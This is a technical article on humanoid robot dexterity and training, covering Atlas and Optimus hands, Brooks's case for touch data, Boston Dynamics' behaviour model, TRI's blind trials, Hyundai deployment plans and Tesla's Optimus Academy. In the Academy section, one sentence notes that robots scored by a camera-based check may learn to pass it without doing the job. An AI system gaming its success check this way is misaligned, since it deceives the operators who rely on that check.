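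The size of the gears helps explain the engineer's concern. Pressing with 14.7 newtons at a fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle takes about 1.2 newton-metres of torque. The teeth of a gear with a 5 mm radius supplying that torque have to withstand about 235 newtons, roughly the weight of 24 kg, every time the hand grips a wet glass. A tendon pulling at the same radius carries the same force. Boston Dynamics faces a similar problem and cuts gears in its own workshop in Massachusetts, where a new part can go into a robot the same day or the next, according to VnExpress' *Bên trong nhà máy sản xuất robot hình người của Boston Dynamics* (2026).

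| | Atlas hand (October 2026) | Optimus hand (third generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers, with thumb | 4 | 5 |
| Degrees of freedom | 13 | 22, unconfirmed |
| Motors | in the joints | in the forearm, on the 2024 design |
| Transmission | gears, no tendons | tendons and gears |
| Touch sensing | pressure sensors in fingertips and palm | touch sensors, with a replaceable "sensing glove" planned |
| Main advantages | sturdy and easy to repair | slim fingers, close match to human movements |
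| What it gives up | little finger, some slimness, low weight in the hand | simple assembly and, so far, durability |

"Hands are a ruthless design trade-off," Rodriguez told IEEE Spectrum (quoted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). According to the magazine, hands that squeeze everything into a human shape end up fragile or expensive and, for now, are good only for research and demonstrations. Rodriguez has an obvious stake in this view, but Tesla's statements about wear and gears support it.

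### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Even a hand that never broke would need a policy that could use it. Tesla trains Optimus largely on video of people at work, and on 26 September 2025 Brooks published an essay arguing that this cannot succeed. (Edwards (2025), in *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*, gives the date.)

Brooks argues that in three successes of machine learning (speech recognition, image labelling and language models), engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered, although people often say the networks worked everything out from raw data. Engineers split speech into frequency bands, for example, using methods developed for telephones to keep compressed voices intelligible. Touch has no such history, because nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back.

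Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long. A video of her hands would show her movements but not the sensations that guided them, so he thinks Tesla and Figure, another American maker of humanoids, are collecting the wrong data.

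Brooks also doubts that humanoids are being trained for the right thing. A policy maps the current sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who in March 2025 called the remaining gap a "few-years-away problem". Both men have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to robot makers and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

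The argument from past successes is weaker than the argument from touch. An image is already a grid of pixels when it leaves the camera, and many recent vision models do without the brain-inspired structure that Brooks emphasises. The match experiment also gives some support to each side. The woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, but she could still sense forces in the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice with touch.

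Robots have already done delicate work without touch sensors, which is the best reply to Brooks. The American start-up Physical Intelligence trains models that receive camera images and joint positions but no touch readings. In November 2025 it reported that one of them could make espresso on a professional machine, fold laundry in real homes and assemble cardboard boxes. The following month it took up challenges from a list by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, which appears in the essay, and showed a robot washing a greasy frying pan. The robots had simple two-jawed grippers, so these tasks did not need human-like fingers either.

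These results come from the company itself, and they do not fully answer Brooks. The training data included many sessions in which people teleoperated the robots, so the policies learned from commands that had worked on those machines, which a video of a person's hands does not contain. The tasks may also need little precision. Holson estimates that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to between 1 and 3 cm, which is enough for folding a towel but coarser than the difference of about 2 mm between the dry and wet grips on the glass.

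Boston Dynamics takes another approach and trains the hand in simulation. Engineers built the new Atlas hand so that a simulator could reproduce its behaviour closely. According to Pplware, the company reports promising early results on fast-moving tasks in which the real hand used only the sensing in its joints. This shows that a policy can learn some dexterous movements without recorded human touch or sensors in the skin. But the hand still senses some contact, because its joints turn easily enough to register forces from the fingertips. Boston Dynamics also partly agrees with Brooks about demonstrations. It finds that gloves and similar recording devices miss the rapid control signals a dexterous hand needs, and considers their data useful mainly for early training.

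Tesla and Figure have also put touch sensors in their robots' hands. Figure claims that the sensors on its newer robot, Figure 03, respond to forces as small as the weight of three grams. Such sensors can help a robot react to a slip, but they cannot supply the touch data missing from videos of people. A robot would have to collect that data through its own practice, and Tesla plans to have thousands of Optimus robots practising. They could eventually produce much of the data that Brooks says is missing, if their sensors and fingers last long enough.

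On this evidence, Brooks is probably right that video of people is not enough for tasks like washing a slippery glass, but too pessimistic if he means that robots need a human-like sense of touch for any useful manual work. To prove him wrong on the harder tasks, a company would have to train a hand mainly on such video, switch off its touch sensors, have it wash unfamiliar glasses and plates at a reasonable speed, and count every breakage. If the hand broke one item in a thousand, a household that washes 30 items a day would lose about one a month. To show with 95 percent confidence that the breakage rate is no higher than that, the hand would have to wash about 3,000 items in a row without breaking any.

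Brooks's side would have to show that the missing touch data is what holds robots back. The clearest test would be to train two versions of a policy on the same tasks, one with touch readings and one without, and keep adding data to both. If the version without touch stopped improving while the other continued, that would strongly support Brooks. If the gap closed as the data grew, touch would only speed up learning, and companies could make up for its absence with more training data.

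## How Atlas learns factory tasks

For work with its hands, Atlas uses a large behavior model, a single policy that learns from demonstrations of many tasks and follows written or spoken instructions. The policies behind its cartwheels cannot sort car parts, because each follows one recording and receives no camera images. Boston Dynamics developed the model with the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) and explained how it works in a technical post in August 2025.

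### From an operator's headset to a neural network

Training starts with teleoperation. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from Atlas's head cameras, holds a controller in each hand, and has trackers on the chest and feet. When the operator's hand moves 1 cm, Atlas's hand moves 1 cm. An early version had no foot trackers, so Atlas had to stand in one place. The foot trackers let the operator make Atlas take a step, or spread its feet and bend its knees to reach the bottom of a bin on the floor.

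The predictive controller that Boston Dynamics used for parkour and dance converts desired hand and foot positions into joint movements, maintains balance and keeps the arms from hitting the body.

Staff then review the recordings, reject poor ones and label the rest with instructions. The training data also includes recordings from simulation, from a test stand with Atlas's upper body but no legs, and from TRI's robots, which are pairs of arms at a table. Boston Dynamics does not say how many demonstrations or hours were recorded on Atlas.

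All of these recordings train one neural network with 450 million adjustable numbers, which is small compared with today's large language models. It receives recent images from the head cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and limbs, and an instruction. From these it calculates 48 future movements at 30 per second, or 1.6 seconds of motion. Atlas usually carries out the first 24, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the network calculates a new set from new images.

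Each movement specifies the positions of the finger joints, the turn of the neck, and the position and angle of the torso, both hands and both feet. If each position-and-angle pair takes six numbers, a movement has 45 numbers and a run has 2,160. The operator gave the same kind of commands, so the network replaces the operator while the predictive controller still handles balance.

The network learns to produce the movements by a technique called flow matching. In its common form, the training software takes a recorded run of movements, *a*, and an equally long list of random numbers, *z*, and blends them:

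blend = (1 − *s*) × *z* + *s* × *a*

where *s* is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and the fraction along with the images, positions and instruction, and it estimates the direction that leads from the random numbers to the recording. Training minimises

(estimated direction − (*a* − *z*))²

Suppose a run consisted of one number, the operator moved the hand to 30 cm, and the random number was −10. With *s* at 0.25, the blend is 0 and the correct direction is 40. Following that direction for the remaining three quarters of the way leads to 30, the operator's position. When Atlas is working, it has no recording to aim for, so the software starts with random numbers and shifts them step by step in the direction the network estimates, until they form a usable run of movements.

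Flow matching helps because operators often do the same job differently. If half of them reached around the left side of a post and half around the right, a network trained to make one best prediction would average the two and drive the hand into the post. With flow matching, the random starting numbers determine whether the hand passes on the left or the right.

### Why Atlas can pick up a dropped part

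A video released with the post shows Atlas clearing a cart of Spot parts in one uncut take. It folds the legs and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a low bin for the face plates, then turns round and moves the remaining parts by the handful from a blue bin to a wheeled container. One policy controls the robot throughout, but each of the three stages starts when the policy receives a new written instruction. Boston Dynamics does not specify whether a person or another program sent these instructions.

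Toyota UK's *AI-powered robot developed by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025) describes how people also interfered with the work by moving the box, partly closing it and putting parts on the floor, and how Atlas coped each time.

The first versions of the policy could not recover from problems such as dropped parts. Operators recorded demonstrations in which the robot did recover, and the team retrained the network on them, without adding a program to detect dropped parts. When a part is on the floor, the robot's images resemble those in the recordings, so the network produces movements like the ones the operators made.

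A policy trained only on flawless demonstrations has no examples of what to do after an error. One small mistake can put the robot in a situation unlike any in the recordings, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Demonstrations of recovery teach it to correct such mistakes. But the interruptions in the video closely resemble the ones the engineers say they trained for, so the video doesn't show how Atlas would handle a problem nobody had demonstrated, such as a part that rolls out of sight under the cart.

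Atlas also responds fairly slowly. It may continue its current run of actions for up to 0.8 seconds before new images change what it does, while a part dropped from 1 m hits the floor in 0.45 seconds. Atlas can respond quickly enough to pick up the part, but is far too slow to catch it or to tighten a slipping grip.

The operator receives touch feedback from the robot, but the policy receives only images and body positions. The policy therefore lacks the touch data that Brooks worries is missing, although the recordings contain commands from operators who had some sense of touch. Boston Dynamics lists force control with touch sensing among its plans for further research.

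The upper-body test stand used the same kind of policy to tie a rope, turn over a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handle a 10 kg car tyre. Soft objects like rope and cloth are very hard to handle with conventional programming because their shape keeps changing. The team could also run the policies at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the demonstrations without much loss in performance, which matters because people tend to work more slowly when controlling a robot than with their own hands.

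In the video, Atlas uses a learned policy to do a rehearsed task under supervision. Boston Dynamics does not report the number of attempts or the success rate.

### What 1,800 blind trials found

One good video cannot show whether a policy trained on many tasks performs better than one trained only on the task shown. The TRI LBM Team (2025) tested this on table-top robot arms in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The researchers first trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Roughly 545 hours came from the institute's own recordings of 532 tasks, and the rest came from public collections. They then fine-tuned copies of the model by continuing the training with demonstrations of a single task, and compared each copy with a policy of the same design trained only on that task.

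Each robot was a pair of arms with two-jawed grippers. Their policies issued ten commands a second. As on Atlas, they planned 1.6 seconds ahead and carried out 0.8 seconds of the plan before planning again. Tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple, then wiping the knife and returning it to its sheath.

The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, each policy attempted a task 50 times under each set of conditions. The order was random, and the person running a trial did not know which policy controlled the robot. A camera overlay helped staff return every object to the same starting place for each policy. Other staff later checked about 27 percent of the recorded results and disagreed about success in 2.3 percent of those.

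Some tests kept the conditions close to those in training. Others changed the lighting, the objects or the robot station. The fine-tuned models did better overall in every group of tasks, but the results for individual tasks were more mixed:

| Tasks and conditions | Where the fine-tuned model succeeded significantly more often |
|---|---|
| Real, already in the broad training, familiar conditions | 2 of 3 tasks |
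| Real, already in the broad training, changed conditions | 2 of 5 comparisons |
| Simulated, already in the broad training, familiar conditions | 3 of 16 tasks |
| Simulated, already in the broad training, changed conditions | 10 of 16 tasks |
| Real, new and complex, familiar conditions | 2 of 5 tasks |
| Simulated, new and complex, familiar conditions | 3 of 5 tasks |
| Simulated, new and complex, changed conditions | 1 of 5 tasks |

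The increase from 3 to 10 of the 16 simulated tasks is the most encouraging result for factory work, where lighting and clutter change constantly. Both kinds of policy generally did worse under changed conditions, but the broadly trained ones held up better.

Broad training also reduced the number of demonstrations each task needed. The fine-tuned models matched the single-task policies with a fifth to a third of the data. In setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations beat a policy trained on all of them, which never completed the task. Performance improved steadily as the researchers added broad training data.

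These results do not show how often such robots usually succeed, because the researchers made the tasks hard, aiming for success about half the time so that differences between policies would show. With 50 attempts and a true success rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and two policies have to differ by roughly 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The TRI LBM Team warns that many robotics papers may be reporting statistical noise because they are based on too few trials.

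In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded 33.5 percent of the time, well below the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. In a factory, a person would have to notice a robot that froze like this and restart it. The researchers had noticed that many recordings began with the arms standing still, for instance because the operator was slow to start, and that this made policies hesitate. They removed these moments from the fine-tuning data for simulated tasks but left them in the broad training data.

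The team later discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating every real-world test would have cost too much, so the researchers checked the effect in simulation. The corrected model performed about the same in familiar conditions and better in changed ones, so the published results may slightly understate the benefit of broad training.

The most important finding for Atlas is that, before fine-tuning, the model could perform many tasks but did not consistently beat the single-task policies, and on real robots it did worse in some conditions. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's small language component, which made it unreliable at following instructions. In Boston Dynamics' video, one policy performed several tasks by following instructions, whereas the study's best results came from separate copies of the model, each specialised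 in one task. The study therefore supports the general method but cannot confirm that a single network will work for a whole factory. It also involved no walking, crouching or balancing.

### What Google DeepMind is meant to add

Larger AI models could help with instructions. The TRI team saw promising early signs from prototypes that combine a bigger language model with vision and movement. Boston Dynamics plans to use such models for longer jobs and open-ended reasoning. In the video, for example, a better model could have detected that the cart was empty and, on its own, triggered the instruction to start on the blue bin.

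In a press release of 5 January 2026, Boston Dynamics said its partnership with Google DeepMind aimed to build DeepMind's models into Atlas to give the robot "greater cognitive capabilities". It also hopes the partnership will help Atlas learn tasks faster and take account of its surroundings. BGR's *Robots Are Taking Over The Human Labor Industry* reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, said at the CES fair that robots should learn as people do, from a handful of examples and a little practice.

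Those were goals, and Boston Dynamics' release describes the integration of Gemini-based AI as still to come. BGR, however, wrote that the Atlas at the fair already had it. The stage demonstration gave no evidence of that, since an engineer was piloting the robot.

Published results from the partnership with DeepMind remain scarce. Press accounts of the opening of RMAC in September 2026 describe what Atlas was practising but do not credit any of it to a DeepMind model. They cover Hyundai's plant rather than DeepMind's laboratory, so they don't rule out progress. Spot's owners can already use Gemini Robotics to interpret inspection images, but reading a gauge correctly doesn't show that a model can control a robot's hands. To show what the partnership has achieved, the companies would have to test Atlas with and without DeepMind's model on the same unfamiliar tasks, preferably in blind trials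 like TRI's.

### From sorting roof racks to a practice plant

The best outside look at Atlas's factory work is a *60 Minutes* report that the American television network CBS broadcast on 4 January 2026. Boston Dynamics invited the programme's reporters to watch the robot learning to work at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia, according to CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*. The report showed the research model of Atlas.

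eWeek's *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor* (2026) reports that Atlas was working in the plant's parts warehouse. Atlas had a separate area there and was learning to sort roof racks and other parts. Weindl's *Atlas sorts car parts* describes this as the first time the robot had performed tasks autonomously under real working conditions.

At Boston Dynamics' headquarters, the correspondent Bill Whitaker watched the scientist Kevin Bergamin train Atlas. Bergamin wore a headset and guided the robot's arms through a task until it succeeded. Whitaker also tried a motion-capture suit, The American Bazaar reports. Recordings from such a suit can serve as examples for the robot to imitate when it practices in simulation, as with the cartwheels.

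This is stronger evidence than a company video because journalists watched Atlas sort real parts in a real building. But Boston Dynamics chose the task, and the press accounts do not say how many parts Atlas sorted, how long it took or how often anyone stepped in. Atlas was also working away from the production line, so a mistake could not have stopped production.

When Boston Dynamics announced the product version of Atlas in January 2026, it said that Hyundai had already had "a completed deployment last year". If that refers to the work in Georgia, "deployment" meant a trial, because Hyundai does not plan to start using Atlas regularly at the plant until 2028.

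Since then, most of the training has moved to RMAC, on the same site. The centre began pilot operations in June 2026 and full operations on 21 September, according to Sports Chosun's *"Atlas" Begins Field Training for Hyundai Motor Factories* (2026). It has vehicle bodies, parts racks and workbenches laid out as in a car plant, so Atlas can make mistakes without disrupting production.

A documentary released on 30 September shows Atlas stopping in front of a car, bending at the waist, gripping a wheel with both hands and lifting it. Atlas also moves components at a workbench, and two Atlas robots work around the same vehicle. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that researchers stand nearby, watching monitors and following every movement. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics produced the film with Bloomberg Media Studios, so it is promotional material, and it is unclear which movements an operator controlled.

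Teleoperation is certainly part of the work at RMAC. Boston Dynamics said when it opened the centre that trainers control the robots remotely, according to ITHome's *现代汽车计划部署 2.5 万台波士顿动力 Atlas 机器人，并建设年产能 3 万台的美国工厂*. This fits the method from August 2025, and for now RMAC may produce more training data than finished skills. The companies plan to move RMAC into a building about ten times as large in 2027 and collect more data there. In January, Boston Dynamics described Atlas as working "autonomously with minimal supervision", but the scenes at RMAC look more like supervised work with some teleoperation.

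### The first jobs and the first customers

Atlas's first regular job will be parts sequencing, starting at the Georgia plant in 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). A car plant often builds different versions of a car one after another, so before the parts reach the line, someone has to take the right ones from storage and arrange them in the order the cars will arrive. If the next three cars need a black roof rack, a silver one and another black one, the delivery rack has to hold them in that order.

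This task suits Atlas's present abilities fairly well. The plant's software can supply the order, and Atlas can identify parts by their barcodes, so it does not have to work out what to fetch. It still has to find each part, grip it, carry it and put it in the right slot. A slot can be a little wider than the part, and a person can correct mistakes in a rack before it reaches the line.

Boston Dynamics intends to move on to parts assembly by 2030, and later to repetitive work with heavy components. Assembly is harder than sequencing because the parts have to fit together. Holson estimates that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to between 1 and 3 cm, which would be good enough for many storage slots but far too imprecise for a bolt hole. The robot also has to control how hard it pushes, and the August 2025 policy could not use touch to do this. On the published schedule, Boston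 Dynamics has about two years after the start of sequencing to solve these problems. The plan for 25,000 robots in Hyundai and Kia plants depends on work like assembly, because sequencing accounts for only some of the jobs in a factory.

GlobalFoundries, the chipmaker that uses Spot in Singapore, will be the first customer outside the car industry to test Atlas. Testing should start at one of its sites in early 2027. According to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries*, the aims are to identify suitable tasks, assess how the robot would fit into the plant, and train it for specific operations. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that Boston Dynamics is also talking to companies in aerospace, logistics, food and the life sciences.

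### Can Atlas learn a new task in under a day?

Boston Dynamics advertises in its product announcement and specification sheet that customers can adapt Atlas to their own application "in less than a day". In the specification sheet, the company also says that once one Atlas has learned a skill, the whole fleet can easily have it.

Robert Playter, then the company's chief executive, was more cautious in an interview with Business Insider. He said a car factory has hundreds of tasks that keep changing, so a useful robot needs to take on a new one within a day or two and be 99.9 percent reliable. The sales material presents something very similar to this requirement as a feature. Playter expected AI to make such robots possible but added, "The AI is not quite there yet", according to Briefly's *Boston Dynamics CEO says his humanoid robots will need to learn*.

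The two statements may concern different things, because Boston Dynamics does not define a "new application". If Atlas can already put roof racks in order and the plant changes the order, the robot only needs new data from the plant's software. Switching from roof racks to door handles requires a different grip and probably some new demonstrations. Pressing a rubber seal into a groove is a new kind of movement, with forces that sorting does not involve. The company lists parts sequencing, loading machines and filling orders as work that Atlas is ready for, so "customizable" may mean fitting one of these to a particular site. Doing that in less than a day is believable, but learning to fit the rubber seal that quickly would be a remarkable achievement.

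Boston Dynamics doesn't say how many demonstrations a new task takes, but figures from the Toyota Research Institute allow an estimate. The institute recorded 46,063 demonstrations of 362 tasks on its real robots in 468 hours, or about 127 per task and 37 seconds each. If a policy trained on a single task needed 300 demonstrations, one already trained on many other tasks would need between 60 and 100. At 37 seconds each, recording these would take 37 minutes to an hour, or perhaps half a day including time to reset the objects and repeat bad attempts. Atlas would probably need longer, since it also has to walk and crouch. Fine-tuning the network could run overnight.

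So a day is a realistic amount of time for teaching a short, simple task. Recording enough human demonstrations also seems manageable. At 100 demonstrations each, the hundred tasks that Playter wants from a useful robot would take about 100 hours to record. In remarks Toyota published in August 2025, Russ Tedrake, who led TRI's side of the project, said he expected the number of demonstrations to fall further as the models improve. Still, a person has to show the robot each task that its training doesn't cover, though Atlas may then do the task without an operator.

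Showing that the robot has learned the task well enough is much harder. If Atlas succeeds in 50 out of 50 test runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent. As with the washing-up test for breakages, showing 99.9 percent reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 37 seconds each, that is 30 hours for one robot, not counting time for resets. Ten robots could do it in about three hours, so a large fleet would make the promise easier to keep. If one run failed, the test would have to be longer, and the policy might need more training.

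If Atlas places one part a minute on a production line, a 99.9 percent success rate means one failure every 16 hours and 40 minutes on average. At 99 percent, it fails every 100 minutes, and at 94 percent, about every 17 minutes. Fifty test runs without a failure could not rule out the 94 percent rate.

A fleet of robots can quickly copy a skill by downloading the same network, but the skill may not work equally well on every robot. Small differences between robot stations can affect a policy, so TRI's changed conditions included stations that had supplied no fine-tuning data for the task. Mass-produced Atlas robots should differ less than research equipment, but their workplaces will not be identical.

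Neither Boston Dynamics' launch material nor the press accounts of RMAC give a success rate for any of this. The job Hyundai has planned starts in 2028, so it cannot have a success rate from regular production yet. The company could publish figures from the practice plant or the 2025 trial, but those would come from easier conditions than a working line.

The schedule is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Atlas was sorting roof racks in 2025, but Hyundai does not expect it to do that kind of work in production until 2028. BGR concludes that the robot will need at least several years of practice. Boston Dynamics could reasonably reply that the first tasks take longest because the company has to build the robots, satisfy safety requirements and gather broad training data, all of which can benefit later tasks.

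GlobalFoundries' test could provide evidence for this reply, because Atlas's earlier training did not take place in a chip plant. The most useful result would be a record, for each task, of how many demonstrations Atlas needed, how many hours passed before it worked without an operator, and how often it failed or needed help over the following weeks.

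## How Tesla trains Optimus and what it has done so far

Boston Dynamics teaches Atlas much of its factory work by having an operator in a headset demonstrate each new task. Tesla wants to train Optimus mainly on video of people working, and later on the robots' own practice. If that succeeds, Optimus could learn many more tasks than a team of operators could demonstrate. Tesla has explained the method only in talks, social-media posts and calls with investors, so the explanation is incomplete.

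### One network and several kinds of data

In Optimus, one neural network receives camera images and an instruction and produces the commands for the joints. Musk summed up this design as "photons in, controls out" on Tesla's earnings call in July 2026. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, has the same basic design but controls steering and pedals instead of joints.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described the training on the same call. According to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026), the network first learns from footage of people, including internet videos of industrial and household tasks and recordings of Tesla's own factory workers. In a later round, it trains on a fairly small number of high-quality demonstrations from a dedicated team. Tesla then plans to have large numbers of robots practise the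 tasks and learn from their successes and failures.

Training a robot broadly first and then on specific tasks is a sensible plan. The Toyota Research Institute found that broad training cut the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by at least two thirds. That result may not apply to Tesla, because Toyota's broad training used recordings from robots, while Tesla's starts with recordings of people.

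Milan Kovac, then head of Optimus engineering, described the switch to video in May 2025, when Tesla released its clip of Optimus doing chores. He wrote that Optimus could now learn much of what it needed directly from first-person video of people, and that this got new tasks started faster than teleoperated recordings alone. One network ran all the tasks in the clip. Learning from third-person video, which makes up most online video, was still a goal.

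First-person video is easier to use because the camera sits roughly where the robot's head cameras are, so the hands enter the picture from the same direction. This would explain why trainers at Fremont reportedly wear helmets with cameras. Stanciuc (2026) relays that detail from a Business Insider report in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, though her outlet had not verified it.

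The main difficulty with video is that it contains no robot commands. When an operator steers a robot, the computer records each command along with the images, and training can minimise

(predicted command − recorded command)²

To turn a video of a worker into robot commands, software typically has to estimate where the hand and fingers are in each image, fit the result to the robot's proportions, and treat the change between images as the command. Suppose a worker's hand moves 3 cm between two images as she puts a battery cell in a tray. If each estimate of the hand's position is off by about 5 mm in a random direction, the inferred movement is off by about 7 mm, nearly a quarter of the actual distance. Random errors average out over many videos, but errors that always go in the same direction don't. The estimates also don't include the force of her grip. Tesla has not disclosed whether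 it labels its videos this way.

Teleoperated demonstrations would fill part of this gap because they include commands for the real robot. Elluswamy did not say whether the high-quality demonstrations he mentioned were teleoperated.

Tesla also has a simulator that grew out of its driving work. Elluswamy presented it at a computer-vision conference in October 2025. An ordinary simulator calculates forces and collisions from equations, whereas this one is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show:

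next images = *f*(earlier images, movement command)

A driving policy can practise inside the simulator. The policy receives predicted images and issues a command, the simulator predicts the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats. Elluswamy also showed the technique generating views of Optimus moving through a factory. It should suit navigation, where a slightly inaccurate image of a wall does little harm. Handling objects is harder to simulate this way, because whether a glass slips depends on friction and pressure, which the images do not show.

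Tesla has not published the size of the network, the hours of video, the number of demonstrations, or any comparison of policies trained with and without the video. Boston Dynamics has disclosed much more about Atlas's network. The Toyota study tested a closely related method in blind trials, but no similar study of Tesla's method exists.

### Does the driving AI carry over?

Part of Tesla's self-driving work carries over to Optimus. The same team writes the software for both, and the two programs share computers. Tesla said in a post, included in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), that it is on track to have 400 megawatts of computing power for training vehicles and humanoids together by the end of 2026. A robot walking through a factory also has to do much of what a self-driving car does, such as judging distances from camera images,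 predicting where people will go and finding a clear path.

Elluswamy claims much more than that. He told investors in July that Optimus will carry out whatever task someone asks for, just as a car with FSD drives itself to whatever address the user enters. But the car's task is always driving, whatever the address. Its software mainly controls steering and speed, while a policy for Optimus has to command dozens of joints. A robot also has to touch things to do most of its useful work, whereas a car is supposed to touch only the road.

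Of what Tesla developed for its cars, the training data carries over least to Optimus. According to Teslarati, Musk said on the October 2026 call that a big difference from the cars was that Optimus has no vast fleet to gather data from. Anyone driving a Tesla can produce a complete demonstration, with camera images, steering angle and pedal positions. If five million cars were each driven for an hour a day, they would produce 1.8 billion hours of demonstrations a year, and the owners would have paid for the cars. People do not operate a robot to do their everyday chores, so Tesla has to pay for almost every hour of Optimus data.

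IBTimes UK says Optimus also learns from data collected by Tesla's vehicles. Footage from the cars may well help with recognising objects or training the simulator, but it shows almost nothing about how to hold a plate. Tesla still needs to build thousands of robots to collect more robot data, which suggests that the footage is not a good substitute.

The cars also show that this approach can take many years, even with plenty of data. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. According to Elluswamy, its first robotaxis without a safety monitor on board began running in Austin around the end of 2025, nine years later. Progress since then has been fast. According to Tesla's post, its cars had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October 2026, which supports the view that the method works eventually.

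METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared the pace of progress in different fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. In software and reasoning, time horizons doubled every two to six months. For Tesla's driving, METR instead measured how long the car goes before the driver has to take over, which doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months at a doubling every four months.

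METR's driving figure is limited because it relies on records that volunteer drivers kept and predates Tesla's robotaxi expansion. Driving also demands far higher reliability than a maths problem does, so the same rate of improvement can look less impressive. Even so, driving is the closest thing to a physical job in Tesla's record, and it improved much more slowly than language models did, which is a good reason not to assume that Optimus will improve as fast as they have.

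### The Optimus Academy

Tesla's answer to the missing fleet is to build one. Musk said in October 2026 that the company needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise a wide range of tasks in what he calls the Optimus Academy. He calls this self-play and compares it to the way toddlers learn. (In AI research, self-play usually means that a program plays a game such as chess against copies of itself. Musk seems to mean trial and error in general.)

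The Academy would apply reinforcement learning to physical robots instead of simulated ones. In a simple version, the movements in each attempt become more or less likely in future according to the weight

score − average score

If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the robot succeeds 40 percent of the time, a success has a weight of 0.6 and a failure has a weight of −0.4. If the robot always fails, every weight is zero and it learns nothing. Tesla therefore needs to train it on video and demonstrations first, so that it is good enough to succeed occasionally.

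A large fleet helps when successes are too rare for one robot to learn from. A robot that practises a one-minute task for 20 hours a day makes 1,200 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, each success takes more than eight days on average. A fleet of 20,000 robots would make 24 million attempts a day and succeed about 2,400 times, which is enough to learn from. Practice on real robots also includes the friction, soft materials and worn gears that simulators model inaccurately.

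In a real academy, however, a broken glass has to be swept up, while a simulator can restore it instantly. Robots could reset some tasks themselves, for example by emptying the tray they have just filled. Each attempt also has to be judged a success or a failure. If a program does this from camera images, the robots may learn to pass its check without doing the job properly.

Staffing could be a serious cost too. If each robot needed help once every eight hours of practice, the fleet would need it 50,000 times a day. At ten minutes each time, that would take about 1,040 full-time workers. If each robot needed help only once a week, about 60 would be enough. If hands wore out as quickly as an unnamed supplier source reported for 2025, replacements for 20,000 robots would cost about $2 billion a year.

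It is unclear whether the Academy is already running. Stanciuc describes it as a plan, while IBTimes UK reports that prototypes already practise together there. *Маск пообещал робота, который будет убирать посуду и выносить мусор* says, without naming its sources, that new robots from Fremont are already collecting data for the programme. Some practice may well have begun, but Tesla has not announced how many robots take part or what they have learned.

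### How much is 16,700 years of practice?

Suppose all 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day for a year:

20,000 × 20 × 365 = 146 million hours

This is about 16,700 years of continuous practice, or half that with 10,000 robots. Twenty hours a day is optimistic because the robots also need time for charging and repairs.

In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (August 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that robots are 100,000 years behind language models in training data. He based this on how long a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. Reading nonstop at 238 words a minute, a person would cover about 12.5 trillion words in 100,000 years.

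On this measure, 20,000 robots training at the Academy would need six years to close the gap. A million robots practising at the same rate would close it in about 44 days. Tesla's Fremont line is meant to reach a million robots a year, but the company would have to build them before it knew whether they could learn to be useful.

The comparison is flawed because an hour of reading and an hour of robot practice aren't equivalent. In an hour, a reader takes in about 14,000 words, while a single camera taking 30 images a second records 108,000 images. The robot's data is much larger, but most of its images are nearly identical to the ones before. Nobody knows how many hours of practice teach a network as much as an hour of text.

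The variety of the training data probably matters more than the number of hours. Text on the internet covers almost everything people write about, whereas a building full of robots might practise a thousand tasks. At 146,000 hours per task, the last thousand hours of loading one kind of tray would add very little. The Toyota researchers got useful results from about 1,700 hours spread over hundreds of tasks. The Academy could collect 86,000 times as much data and still produce a robot that can't do its tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen.

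Robots may not need anything like 100,000 years of experience, since people learn physical skills with far less. By age 20, a person has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and most can wash a glass. A year at the Academy would provide as many hours of experience as 1,250 such lives. Evolution gave people a head start, but robots also get one if they start with networks already trained on text, images and video. Better learning methods could therefore shrink the gap without any more robots.

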